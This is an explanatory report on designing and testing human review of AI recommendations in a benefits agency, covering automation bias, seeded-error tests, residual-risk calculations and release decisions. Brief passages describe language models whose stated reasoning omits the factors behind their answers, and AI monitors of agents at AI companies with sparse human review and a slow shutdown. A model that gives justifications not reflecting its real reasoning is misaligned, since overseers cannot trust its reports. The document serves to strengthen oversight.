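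Another version shows reviewers the AI's advice only when they ask for it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 80 people decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. When participants had to request its answer, they did so for about 27% of the pairs, and their overall accuracy was no better than when the answer was always visible. They did worse on pairs that the AI had right, and perhaps slightly better on those it had wrong. They were also more likely to follow advice they had requested.

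Having reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's can still reassure the public. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants imagined a medical consultation, and their aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician formed an opinion before looking at the AI's. They saw this order as protection against over-reliance on the AI. An agency could therefore gain applicants' trust with such a procedure even if it catches few additional errors.

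There are better reasons for officers to judge a case before they see the system's output. It takes longer, but it makes them open the records and gives the agency a record of what each officer would have decided alone. Schlicker and colleagues suggest it may also preserve officers' skills.

### Warnings about AI error

A warning takes much less work than an extra judgement. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI labelled 60 samples and got 10 wrong, all with the same mix of cells. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who misclassified one of those 10 samples had missed the AI's error.

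| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | No accuracy information | 29% |
| 2 (198 online participants) | General warning about errors and bias | About 17% |
| | No warning | About 30% |
| 3 (243 online participants) | The same general warning | 32% |
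| | No warning | 35% |
| | Warning, but no AI recommendations | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error rather than accuracy. The first experiment's results fit this advice, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. The general warning nearly halved the missed errors in the second experiment. It made no clear difference in the third, which used almost the same procedure, so an assessor shouldn't expect a warning to help much.

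The last row shows that the task was easy without AI, since people working alone got only 4% of these samples wrong. Those with the AI got about a third wrong, whether or not they had read the warning. Over 80% of the people with AI in that experiment said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong didn't tell them which recommendations to reject.

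Some participants also kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. In the third experiment, the error rate on the same type of sample was 24% for people who had used the AI without a warning, 15% for those who had been warned, and 6% for those who had never used it. The warning seems more useful at this stage, since the warned group no longer did clearly worse than people who had never used the AI. If a benefits system repeatedly misapplies the rule on how long an illness must last, the officers who use it could learn the same mistake. Asking them to judge each case before seeing the system's answer would then provide little protection, because they would already be making the same error themselves.

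Warnings could also make people reject good advice. In the first experiment they did not, but most of the correctly labelled samples were so easy that participants were unlikely to misjudge them. In an earlier study by Kokje and colleagues, participants followed an AI less when the researchers described it as less accurate, although its real accuracy was the same.

### Explanations and confidence scores

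Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help a reviewer see where the system went wrong. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations made no significant difference to the joint performance of people and AI. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* summarises a randomised study in which clinicians became less accurate when they used a biased model, and explanations did not fully make up for this.

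Relins and Birks cite experiments in which a language model's stated reasoning often left out the factors that had determined its answer. A model's justification for recommending a refusal may therefore be plausible without reflecting how the model reached that recommendation, so an officer cannot verify the recommendation just by finding the justification convincing.

The most useful explanation for a benefits officer is probably one that cites a source outside the system's own text. "The applicant's condition appears manageable" gives the officer nothing to check, but if the system writes "Dr Shah's letter of 3 March, page 41, gives a recovery time of six weeks", the officer can open page 41 and check the figure.

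A confidence score is meant to direct reviewers' attention to the weakest recommendations, which works only if the system is wrong more often when its score is low. When a well-calibrated system reports 90% confidence, for example, it is right about 90% of the time. Kokje and colleagues describe three earlier face-matching studies that gave people a similarity score for each pair of photographs. None found that the scores reduced reliance on wrong advice. In the one study where scores improved performance, the improvement was slight and occurred only when the advice was right.

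### Sending only doubtful cases to people

An agency can also have officers read only the cases with low confidence scores. They would have more time for each file, and errors would be more common in those files, which should help them stay alert.

Suppose the system marks 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly applications as doubtful, and these contain 210 of the 300 wrongful recommendations to refuse. Suppose also that officers catch 40% of errors when they read everything quickly and 80% when they read only the doubtful files slowly:

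| | Read all 10,000 quickly | Read 2,000 slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the files read | 300 | 210 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 168 |
| Errors that reach applicants | 180 | 132 |

Selective review does better on these assumptions, but it can catch at most 70% of the errors. The other 90 are in files that officers don't review because the system was confident, so they reach applicants however good the officers are. Confident errors are a problem in practice too. The software used in the Swedish breast screening trial gave its top risk score to fewer than half of the cancers that screening had missed.

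The agency should also have officers fully read a random sample of the confident files. If they read 400 of the 8,000, they can expect to find four or five of the 90 errors. This helps very few applicants directly, but it gives the agency its only regular evidence about files that otherwise go unread. If officers found 12 errors in a sample, the agency would know that the confidence score had stopped working or that the applications had changed.

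Selective review also makes unread refusals automatic decisions, with the legal consequences that follow. Selecting files by outcome is safer. If the system recommends refusing 3,000 applications, officers could read all 3,000 and a random sample of the grants. An officer would then read every wrongful refusal, and one file in ten would contain an error instead of one in 33. The agency would accept that most wrongful grants go through unread, which seems reasonable if it cares more about people losing an income than about overpayments.

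### Second readers, workload and training

A second reader helps to the extent that the two readers make different mistakes. If each officer catches 60% of errors independently, the first misses 120 of the 300 and the second reduces that to 48. But suppose half of the 120 are errors that any officer using the same manual would miss, as Michigan's investigators did when they averaged wages. The second officer can then catch only 60% of the other 60, which leaves 84 errors even if the second officer hasn't seen the first one's answer.

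Having a second officer read every file is expensive, so the agency might use one only where the first officer disagrees with the system. This would mainly prevent wrong overrides. To catch more wrongful refusals, the agency would have to send the second officer files that the first officer and the system both marked for refusal.

The research on limiting workload is mixed, and the case for it rests partly on common sense. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people anchored more on AI suggestions when they had less time, and a review cited by Recchia and colleagues found that mental load makes automation bias worse. But *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. A daily case limit gives officers time to read carefully, but they may use that time to reread the summary.

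General training on AI was not enough to protect the doctors in Pakistan from the errors planted in ChatGPT's advice. The article on sepsis care recommends more specific exercises, such as practising with deliberately wrong recommendations, looking for contradictions and pausing when the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition. The article does not test them, but they would at least let officers practise the skill they need.

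The order of the examples may matter too. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied on a system more and made more errors if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Trainers could show officers some bad recommendations on the first day, although Vicente and Matute note that a poor first impression can make people too reluctant to use a system. Officers also need training in the benefit rules, because misapplied rules are hard to spot.

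### When checking means redoing the work

Relins and Birks make a more basic objection to human review, using the example of policing. A traditional risk tool gives an officer a score, and the officer decides whether it makes sense given other things the officer knows, without repeating the calculation. A general-purpose language model instead writes the analysis that the officer would have written. To find an error in it, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out from the evidence. The reviewer can therefore check the analysis only by doing the job the agency bought the system to do. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation can't have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight.

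Some work is much easier to check than to do. Suppose a 200-page medical file contains one sentence showing that an applicant cannot stand for more than ten minutes. An officer might need an hour to find it. If the system gives the page number, the officer needs less than a minute to check that the sentence is there.

Now suppose the system recommends refusal because nothing in the file shows that the illness will last a year. No single page can confirm this, so the officer has to read the whole file, which takes about as long as it would have without the system. Many wrongful refusals are probably like this, because a refusal often depends on evidence the system did not find, while a grant depends on evidence it can cite. The argument is therefore strongest for refusals, where mistakes do the most harm.

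Quick checks can also miss problems. A reviewer may confirm that a quoted sentence is on page 41 but miss a letter on page 160 that contradicts it. Problems get missed even in programming, where automatic tests make checking easy. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

Relins and Birks overstate one point when they say that the system's contribution is redundant if a reviewer can produce the correct analysis. An officer who reads the whole file may still overlook something that the system found, and two imperfect readings can be better than one. In that case, the agency is paying for accuracy instead of saving time, and it should state this in its business case. It could also follow Relins and Birks' advice to use a narrow tool wherever one will do the job.

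### What the benefits officer should see, and for how long

The agency can start by reducing what officers have to check. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a research workflow in which ordinary code handles routine steps and people make the judgements before they can see the results. The paper did not measure how the reviewers behaved, but the division of work is sensible. Fixed rules can compare an applicant's income with the limit without a language model, so officers can concentrate on the medical evidence.

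Officers would receive every recommended refusal and a random sample of recommended grants, mixed together. Mixing them only partly hides the system's recommendation, because officers will soon learn that most of the files are recommended refusals. Adding more grants would hide it better but would take more of the officers' time.

The first screen would show the eligibility conditions and the original records in date order, with no summary or recommendation. For each medical eligibility condition, the officer would record whether the applicant meets it and which page the evidence is on. If the agency lacks the resources to do this for every file, it could do it for one in five and show the recommendation from the start on the others.

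The second screen would show the recommendation, the condition the system marked as unmet and links to the pages it cited. It would also list the documents the system did not cite, since a missed letter is most likely to be among them. A short notice would give the measured error rate, for example "1 in 10 recommended refusals is wrong". The agency would leave out the confidence score until it had checked that recommendations with low scores are wrong more often.

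Agreeing with the system's recommendation should take the officer as much effort as disagreeing, such as writing one sentence with a page reference in either case. Managers should not set a target for how often officers agree or treat a rejected recommendation as a delay. A refusal letter would go out only after the officer signs, and any payment the applicant already receives would continue until then.

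The agency can work out how many minutes to allow per file by timing experienced officers who decide similar files without the system, since none of these experiments gives a correct number. If the officers need 20 minutes for a typical refusal and an hour for a long one, the schedule should start from those times. The agency can allow less time for refusals that depend on a single page, but not for those that depend on something missing from the file.

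## Testing the review step, calculating the remaining risk and deciding on release

The benefits agency has now designed its review step but has no evidence of how many errors its officers will catch. It can gather that evidence in a pilot before release, then calculate how many wrongful refusals would still reach applicants and compare the number with a limit it set in advance.

### Calculating the errors that remain

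The calculation uses the number of cases, the system's error rate, the share of cases that people review and their catch rate:

harmful errors left = cases × error rate × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate)

Assume that the system wrongly recommends refusing 2% of the agency's 10,000 monthly applications, a little better than the 3% in the earlier examples. It then makes 200 errors a month. The catch rates below are also assumptions, and officers review every application:

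| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 20 |
| 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 30% | 60 | 140 |

If officers caught 60% of errors but reviewed only a random half of the applications, 140 errors would remain, the same number as if they reviewed every application and caught 30% of errors. When the agency selects the files instead of drawing them at random, "share reviewed" has to mean the share of all errors found in those files. In the earlier example of selective review, that share was 70%, although officers read only a fifth of the files.

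The share of records that people review can be tiny. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week and people review about 50. Other AI systems help choose those 50, so the selection may well include the worst problems, but even careful reviewers can't catch problems in records they never see.

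Wrong overrides need their own line:

new errors = cases × (1 − error rate) × share reviewed × wrong override rate

If officers overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct recommendations, they add 98 errors. With a catch rate of 30%, they would prevent only 60, so the agency would make more mistakes with review than without it. At a catch rate of 60%, review reduces the total number of errors only if officers overturn fewer than about 1.2% of the correct recommendations. Comparing the number of errors isn't enough, though, because some of the new errors will be wrongful grants, which do less harm than wrongful refusals.

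*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) applies a similar calculation to SNAP, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. In this simulation, AI flags payment errors and a person tries to correct them, which takes time even when the correction fails. If reviewers correct 60% of the real errors flagged to them, 17 jurisdictions meet the target for payment errors. If they correct all of them, 21 do. On these assumptions, perfect correction has the same effect as raising the AI's detection rate from 80% to 100%, which also brings the number to 21.

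### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

An agency can't measure its catch rate by asking officers how well they are doing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that had no visible signs, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to test whether reviewers find it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US regulators already require such tests in other fields. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the tester knows, and airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons in real luggage. Pistillo and colleagues want AI developers to report what share of seeded errors gets past both their AI monitors and their staff. Their employer, Apollo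 Research, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors in this way, but they know of no published test of the human reviewers at any AI developer.

Suppose the benefits agency seeds 50 wrongful refusals in its pilot and officers find 40. The measured catch rate is 80%, so 40 of the 200 monthly errors would remain. But 50 seeds is a small sample. The 95% interval, calculated with Wilson's method for proportions, runs from about 67% to 89%, so between 22 and 66 errors could remain. If the agency seeds 200 and officers find 160, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%, and between 30 and 52 errors could remain.

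The system's error rate is an estimate too. If the agency found 20 errors in 1,000 past applications, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.3% and 3.1%. Taking the favourable end of both estimates gives about 15 wrongful refusals a month, and taking the unfavourable end of both gives about 100. Both extremes are unlikely, but reporting only "40" hides a lot of uncertainty.

Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the test was unrepresentative. Officers may spot the seeded errors more easily than real ones, or read more carefully because they know about the test.

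### Choosing realistic seeds

The mix of error types among the seeds can change the result considerably. Suppose 25 of the 50 seeds are wrong dates and officers find all of them, while the other 25 are refusals that overlook a specialist's letter and officers find 15. They still find 40 of the 50. But if four-fifths of the system's real errors are overlooked letters, the catch rate in practice is 68%, and 64 errors remain instead of 40.

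The best seeds are probably the system's own mistakes. The agency already has these from testing the system on past applications, and it can give some to officers who haven't seen the files.

Errors that staff invent may be easier to spot. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests measuring the difference with a ratio:

ratio = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently seeded errors

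A ratio of 1 means that reviewers miss invented errors and the system's own errors at the same rate. If officers missed 20% of invented errors but 35% of the system's own, the ratio would be 1.75, and 70 errors a month would remain instead of 40. Ghanem developed the ratio for software security and hasn't tested it in an experiment, but an agency could calculate it from a single pilot that seeds both kinds of error.

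Airports have far more experience with seeding. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a picture of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to about 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

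Screeners who found more of the seeded images also did better in the covert tests. A seeded score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of finding the real item by almost half. But the screeners scored higher on the seeded images than in the covert tests, where they averaged 79%. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who finds 90% of the seeded images to find 90% of real threats. The seeded scores were still good for comparing screeners and following performance over time.

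Some of the images looked artificial, and screeners may have come to recognise others. Scores rose over the four years even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity. An earlier paper on the same method, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommends a large library of seeds that represents what screeners have to find. For the benefits agency, this means using seeds that cover many illnesses, document types and eligibility rules, and replacing seeds that nearly everyone catches.

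### Rare seeds and reviewers who expect them

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, so a pilot with an error in every second file would probably overstate how well officers catch errors. To seed 50 errors at a rate of 2%, the agency needs about 2,500 files, or a quarter of a month's applications. Even then, officers will see errors about twice as often as normal, because the files also contain real ones. Reading the 50 seeded files adds only about 17 hours of work, at 20 minutes each.

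Pistillo and colleagues expect tests like these to overstate how much reviewers detect in practice, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. US airports have had this problem even with covert tests. In 2015, the Transportation Security Administration judged earlier results from one of its programmes unreliable and probably too favourable to the screeners, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office (GAO). It then hired a contractor to run independent validation tests. In 2019, GAO reported that some testers had repeatedly visited the same airports, where staff might recognise them. New rules required testers to wait before returning.

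The agency should probably tell officers that it uses seeds, but not when it uses them or which files they are. Secret testing could damage trust, and officers would soon find out anyway. The agency should also continue seeding after release. If officers read carefully because any file might be a test, the pilot result applies only while seeding continues.

A permanent programme would also show whether the catch rate falls as officers get used to the system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people in his own research came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

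Seeds are much less useful for judging individual officers. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 seeds per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. If a score could affect someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 seeds depending on the period. A benefits officer who reads 390 files a month would see about eight seeds, so even 100 would take roughly a year.

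### Keeping seeds away from real decisions

A seeded refusal must never take effect. During the pilot, the agency can have other officers decide every real application in the usual way and let only those decisions count. This doubles the work for 2,500 files, but nobody loses a benefit because of the test. The officers in the pilot may take less care if they know their decisions have no effect, so the agency should repeat the measurement once the system is in use.

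After release, the agency can make seeds from closed cases by replacing the names and reference numbers with invented ones, and have the software block any letter or payment a seed would trigger. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of seeds and check each day that none has left the test. Medical records remain sensitive even without a name, so the agency also needs a legal basis for reusing them.

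Altering the recommendation on a live application would be more realistic than using a closed case, but riskier. An airport screener who finds a seeded weapon has to examine the bag again without it, because the bag may also contain a real one. The benefits agency would likewise have to cancel the altered recommendation and have an officer decide the application again, even if the first officer hadn't noticed the error. Closed cases seem the better choice, unless officers can easily tell them from current ones.

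### Whether the officers have time

A promise to review every application is credible only if the reviewers have enough time. At three minutes per case, 10,000 cases a month take 500 hours. If each reviewer has 130 hours a month for reading after leave, meetings and training, the agency needs four reviewers, while a single reviewer would have only 47 seconds per case.

Three minutes is short for a medical file, and at 20 minutes the agency would need 26 reviewers. It can reduce that number by having officers read only some of the files, but it must then lower the share reviewed in the formula to match.

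The number of files that people must read also depends on the system, and a supplier's accuracy figure doesn't show how much review its system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If those shares applied to the benefits agency, the difference would be 960 files a month, or 320 hours of review at 20 minutes a file.

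*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a way to decide whether thorough checking is worth the time. In its experiment, an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs that might contain one wrong figure. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment valued a lookup at 3 minutes and an error that got through at 10 hours, so the full check of 27 minutes paid for itself when more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong:

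break-even error rate = cost of a full check ÷ cost of an error that gets through

The reviewer was not a person, so its catch rates don't apply to officers, but the agency can still use the break-even rule. At an error rate of 2%, officers do fifty 20-minute checks for each error, which takes about 17 hours. If they catch 90% of the errors, preventing one wrongful refusal takes about 18.5 hours. An appeal alone might take that much of everyone's combined time, and the applicant may also have gone without income for months, so the longer check seems justified.

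Applications can also increase after the agency has set its staffing. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* describes how a team that used to review 50 decisions a day may soon face 500, and can start approving decisions without reviewing them, even though nobody decided that it should. With the same staff, each decision would get a tenth of the time. Ghanem's rule that a reviewer without enough time doesn't count as oversight is strict but sensible. If the agency can give each case only 47 seconds, it should enter a catch rate measured at 47 seconds, use the system for fewer applications or not use it.

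### Why a second reader helps less than expected

If two officers each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%. Then 8 of the 200 errors would reach applicants, compared with 40 after a single reading.

But some errors are invisible to both officers, perhaps because a decisive letter never reached the file. Suppose a tenth of all errors are like this. Each officer still misses 20% in total, made up of the invisible tenth and one in nine of the rest. Both officers then miss the whole of the invisible tenth plus about 1% of all errors by coincidence:

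10% + 90% × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

The second reading prevents 18 errors instead of the expected 32. It leaves 22, nearly three times the number calculated by assuming independence. At three minutes per case, it takes another 500 hours, or 28 hours per prevented error instead of 16.

The general version adds a term for shared difficulty:

share both miss = miss rate of reader A × miss rate of reader B + covariance

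The covariance is positive when the same files are hard for both readers, and in the example it is about 7 percentage points. Ghanem takes the idea from Eckhardt and Lee, who modelled computer programs written separately to the same specification. Knight and Leveson later tested 27 such programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training tend to make similar mistakes in the same difficult places, even when they work separately.

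AI reviewers also miss errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and pooling the findings of all the systems raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He didn't count false alarms, which pooling would probably also increase.

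The agency could reduce the overlap by having one officer decide from the file and another phone the applicant to ask whether anything is missing. A call can reveal the missing letter, but rereading the file can't. The agency can check whether the extra reader is worthwhile by giving both readers the same seeds and counting how many both miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

### A measured result against a fixed credit

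A fixed credit for human review is the same whether the officers miss 140 wrongful refusals a month or 20. Someone who misread the 15% deduction in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire as a reduction in harm would estimate that the officers miss 170 a month. Crediting review with a tenfold reduction, as safety engineers might for an operator who responds to an alarm, would give an estimate of 20.

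The pilot result of 22 to 66 is outside both figures. So a fixed credit can be too small as well as too large, and an agency with good reviewers has reason to object to the 15%. If officers also overturn many correct recommendations, even a small credit may be too large.

A scale of 1 to 5 may not show the effect of review. On the UK Government's likelihood scale, the benefits system scores 1 if the assessor considers a single application and 5 if the assessor considers a whole month, whether there is no review or officers catch 90% of the errors. The agency should write the expected number of wrongful refusals, with its range, beside the rating.

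### Setting the limits before the results

The agency should decide before the pilot how many wrongful refusals it will accept, how many seeds it will use and which end of the interval it will compare with the limit. If managers see the results first, they may be tempted to set a limit that the system has already met.

Suppose the limit is 60 wrongful refusals a month, and the system is judged by the unfavourable end of the interval for the catch rate, taking the 200 errors as given. With 40 of 50 seeds found, the best estimate is 40 wrongful refusals a month but the unfavourable end is 66, so the system fails. With 160 of 200 found, the unfavourable end is 52 and it passes. The catch rate is 80% in both tests, but the larger test estimates it more precisely. The agency needs to fix the number of seeds beforehand so that it can't keep adding them until the system passes.

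The agency can compare the limit with the number of people officers wrongly refused each month before it had the system. If that number was 150, a limit of 60 would require a clear improvement. The agency also needs limits for wrong overrides and for particular groups. A total of 40 errors might be acceptable if they are spread across all applicants, but not if 30 of them affect people with one illness.

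### Who accepts what remains

Ghanem separates three roles. The operator approves individual actions, the supervisor sets limits on the system and monitors it, and the accountable owner accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome. The owner should be independent of the team that builds or runs the system. In the benefits agency, an officer who signs a refusal can answer for that file, but not for the 22 to 66 wrongful refusals a month that the review step is expected to miss. A senior official with the power to block release should accept those in writing.

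Before that official decides, someone independent should try to find fault with the assessment. In its 2026 guidance on banks' statistical models, the Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge". The challengers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. According to the guidance, the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation chart.

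For the benefits agency, a challenger could choose some of the errors planted to test the officers, read the files in which officers missed an error, and redo the staffing calculation. If the challenger can comment only after the director has announced a launch date, the agency has a challenger with expertise and perhaps independence, but without the standing to influence the decision.

Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. When an urgent need makes that impossible, the guidance suggests telling the relevant people about the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A backlog of benefit claims could be such a need. The agency might then use the system only to put letters in date order, and wait for the pilot before showing officers any recommendation to refuse a claim.

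### A limited first release

Even a system that passes should start on a small scale, such as one type of benefit and 1,000 applications a month. At an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 80%, the system would make 20 errors a month, and about four would reach applicants. At that volume, the agency could have experienced staff decide every refusal again, which would also show whether officers catch real errors as often as seeded ones.

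A small release can't reliably reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one application in 2,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 1,000, but at full volume it would affect about five people a month. The agency should therefore widen the release in steps and keep checking, even if no faults appear in the first month.

The release decision should also state which actions still need a person's approval. Ghanem's criteria include how severe an error would be, how easily someone can undo it, and whether an independent check exists. He considers reversibility the most important, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. The agency might let the system request missing documents without approval, since an unnecessary request does little harm. Refusals would still need approval until the agency had much better evidence about the system, because a wrongful refusal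 can cost an applicant months of income.

### What to monitor after release

The agency can follow the review step with a few regular measurements:

- the catch rate on seeded errors, by type of error
- the results of re-deciding a random sample of files, including those where the officer agreed with the system
- the time officers spend per file and the number of files waiting
- officers' accuracy on occasional files without any recommendation
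- successful appeals, by illness and type of benefit

An override rate is hard to interpret by itself, but Ghanem points out that an officer who never overrides a system with a known error rate isn't reviewing its output.

How quickly the agency responds to a fault also matters. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an AI system's action to the alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the agent's run.

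A benefits system usually does harm more slowly, but the harm accumulates. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 2% to 6%, the agency handles 500 applications a day, and review catches 80% of the errors. Six people a day would be wrongly refused instead of two, so each five-day working week of delay would add 20 wrongful refusals. Reopening a month's 3,000 refusals at 20 minutes each would then take 1,000 hours, or nearly eight reviewers for a month on top of the normal work. The agency should know before release where those reviewers would come from, and it should also practise switching the system off and returning to ordinary processing.

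The monitoring data also need checking. GAO found that US airports' reports on seeded images were incomplete in every year it examined, from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. If results are missing mostly from the busiest offices, the average catch rate will look better than it is.

### Changes that require a new assessment

Canada's federal departments must update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's function or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle high volumes, affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or have one of the two highest impact levels. The benefits system would meet at least two of these conditions.

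An agency also has to decide how much of the assessment to repeat:

| Change | What the agency should repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or supplier | Error rate on past applications, then a seeded test with the new system's own errors |
| New benefit type or eligibility rule | The whole assessment |
| Less time per file or a redesigned screen | Seeded test and staffing sum |
| Many new officers | Seeded test and files without recommendations |
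| Permission to send letters or change records | The whole assessment, including the rating for autonomy |

The old seeded errors aren't enough to test the review step after a model update, even one that improves accuracy, because the new model may make fewer errors overall but more of the kind that officers miss.

### A written review and a working one

An article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, separates three things that organisations call a control: the statement of what should happen, the mechanism that makes it happen, and the evidence that it did happen. Auditors have long made a similar distinction. Applied to the benefits agency, it looks like this:

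| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Statement | "An officer reviews every recommended refusal" |
| Mechanism | The software holds each letter until an officer with the original records and enough time signs it |
| Evidence | Logs of the records opened, seeded-error results and the agency's response to missed seeds |

The statement is useful because it gives somebody a duty, but an assessor who lowers the risk rating because of it is relying on a written commitment, not evidence that the review takes place. Even if it does, it may not work, for instance if officers open every record but only skim it. Logs can't settle whether the review works. Seeded errors provide better evidence because they test whether officers catch mistakes.

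The article suggests checking a control's trigger, who acts, what information and authority that person has, the timing, the evidence, the response and the feedback. Organisations are probably most likely to neglect the response and feedback. If an officer finds that the system misreads one hospital's letters, correcting that file helps only one applicant. Unless the agency also searches for similar files and tells the supplier, the next officer will have to find the same error.

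Some assessments exist mainly so that a project can show it has one. An assessor or auditor can look for these signs:

- The assessment credits human review but contains no catch rate, or gives a round number with no test behind it.
- The agency signed it after announcing the launch date.
- Someone changed the limit after seeing the pilot results.
- The promised minutes per case, multiplied by the number of cases, exceed the reviewers' working hours.
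- The seeds were all simple errors and officers found every one.
- Several risks score just below the threshold for further scrutiny.
- The same paragraph answers questions about different harms.
- Nobody can name the person who accepted the remaining risk, or that person never saw the results.
- The model has changed since the assessment, but the assessment hasn't.

Any one of these may have an innocent explanation. A small project can have a single serious risk, and officers sometimes find every seeded error. A quick way to investigate is to ask the agency which seeded error its officers last missed and what it changed as a result. An agency that tests its review step regularly will have an example, because no group of officers catches everything.
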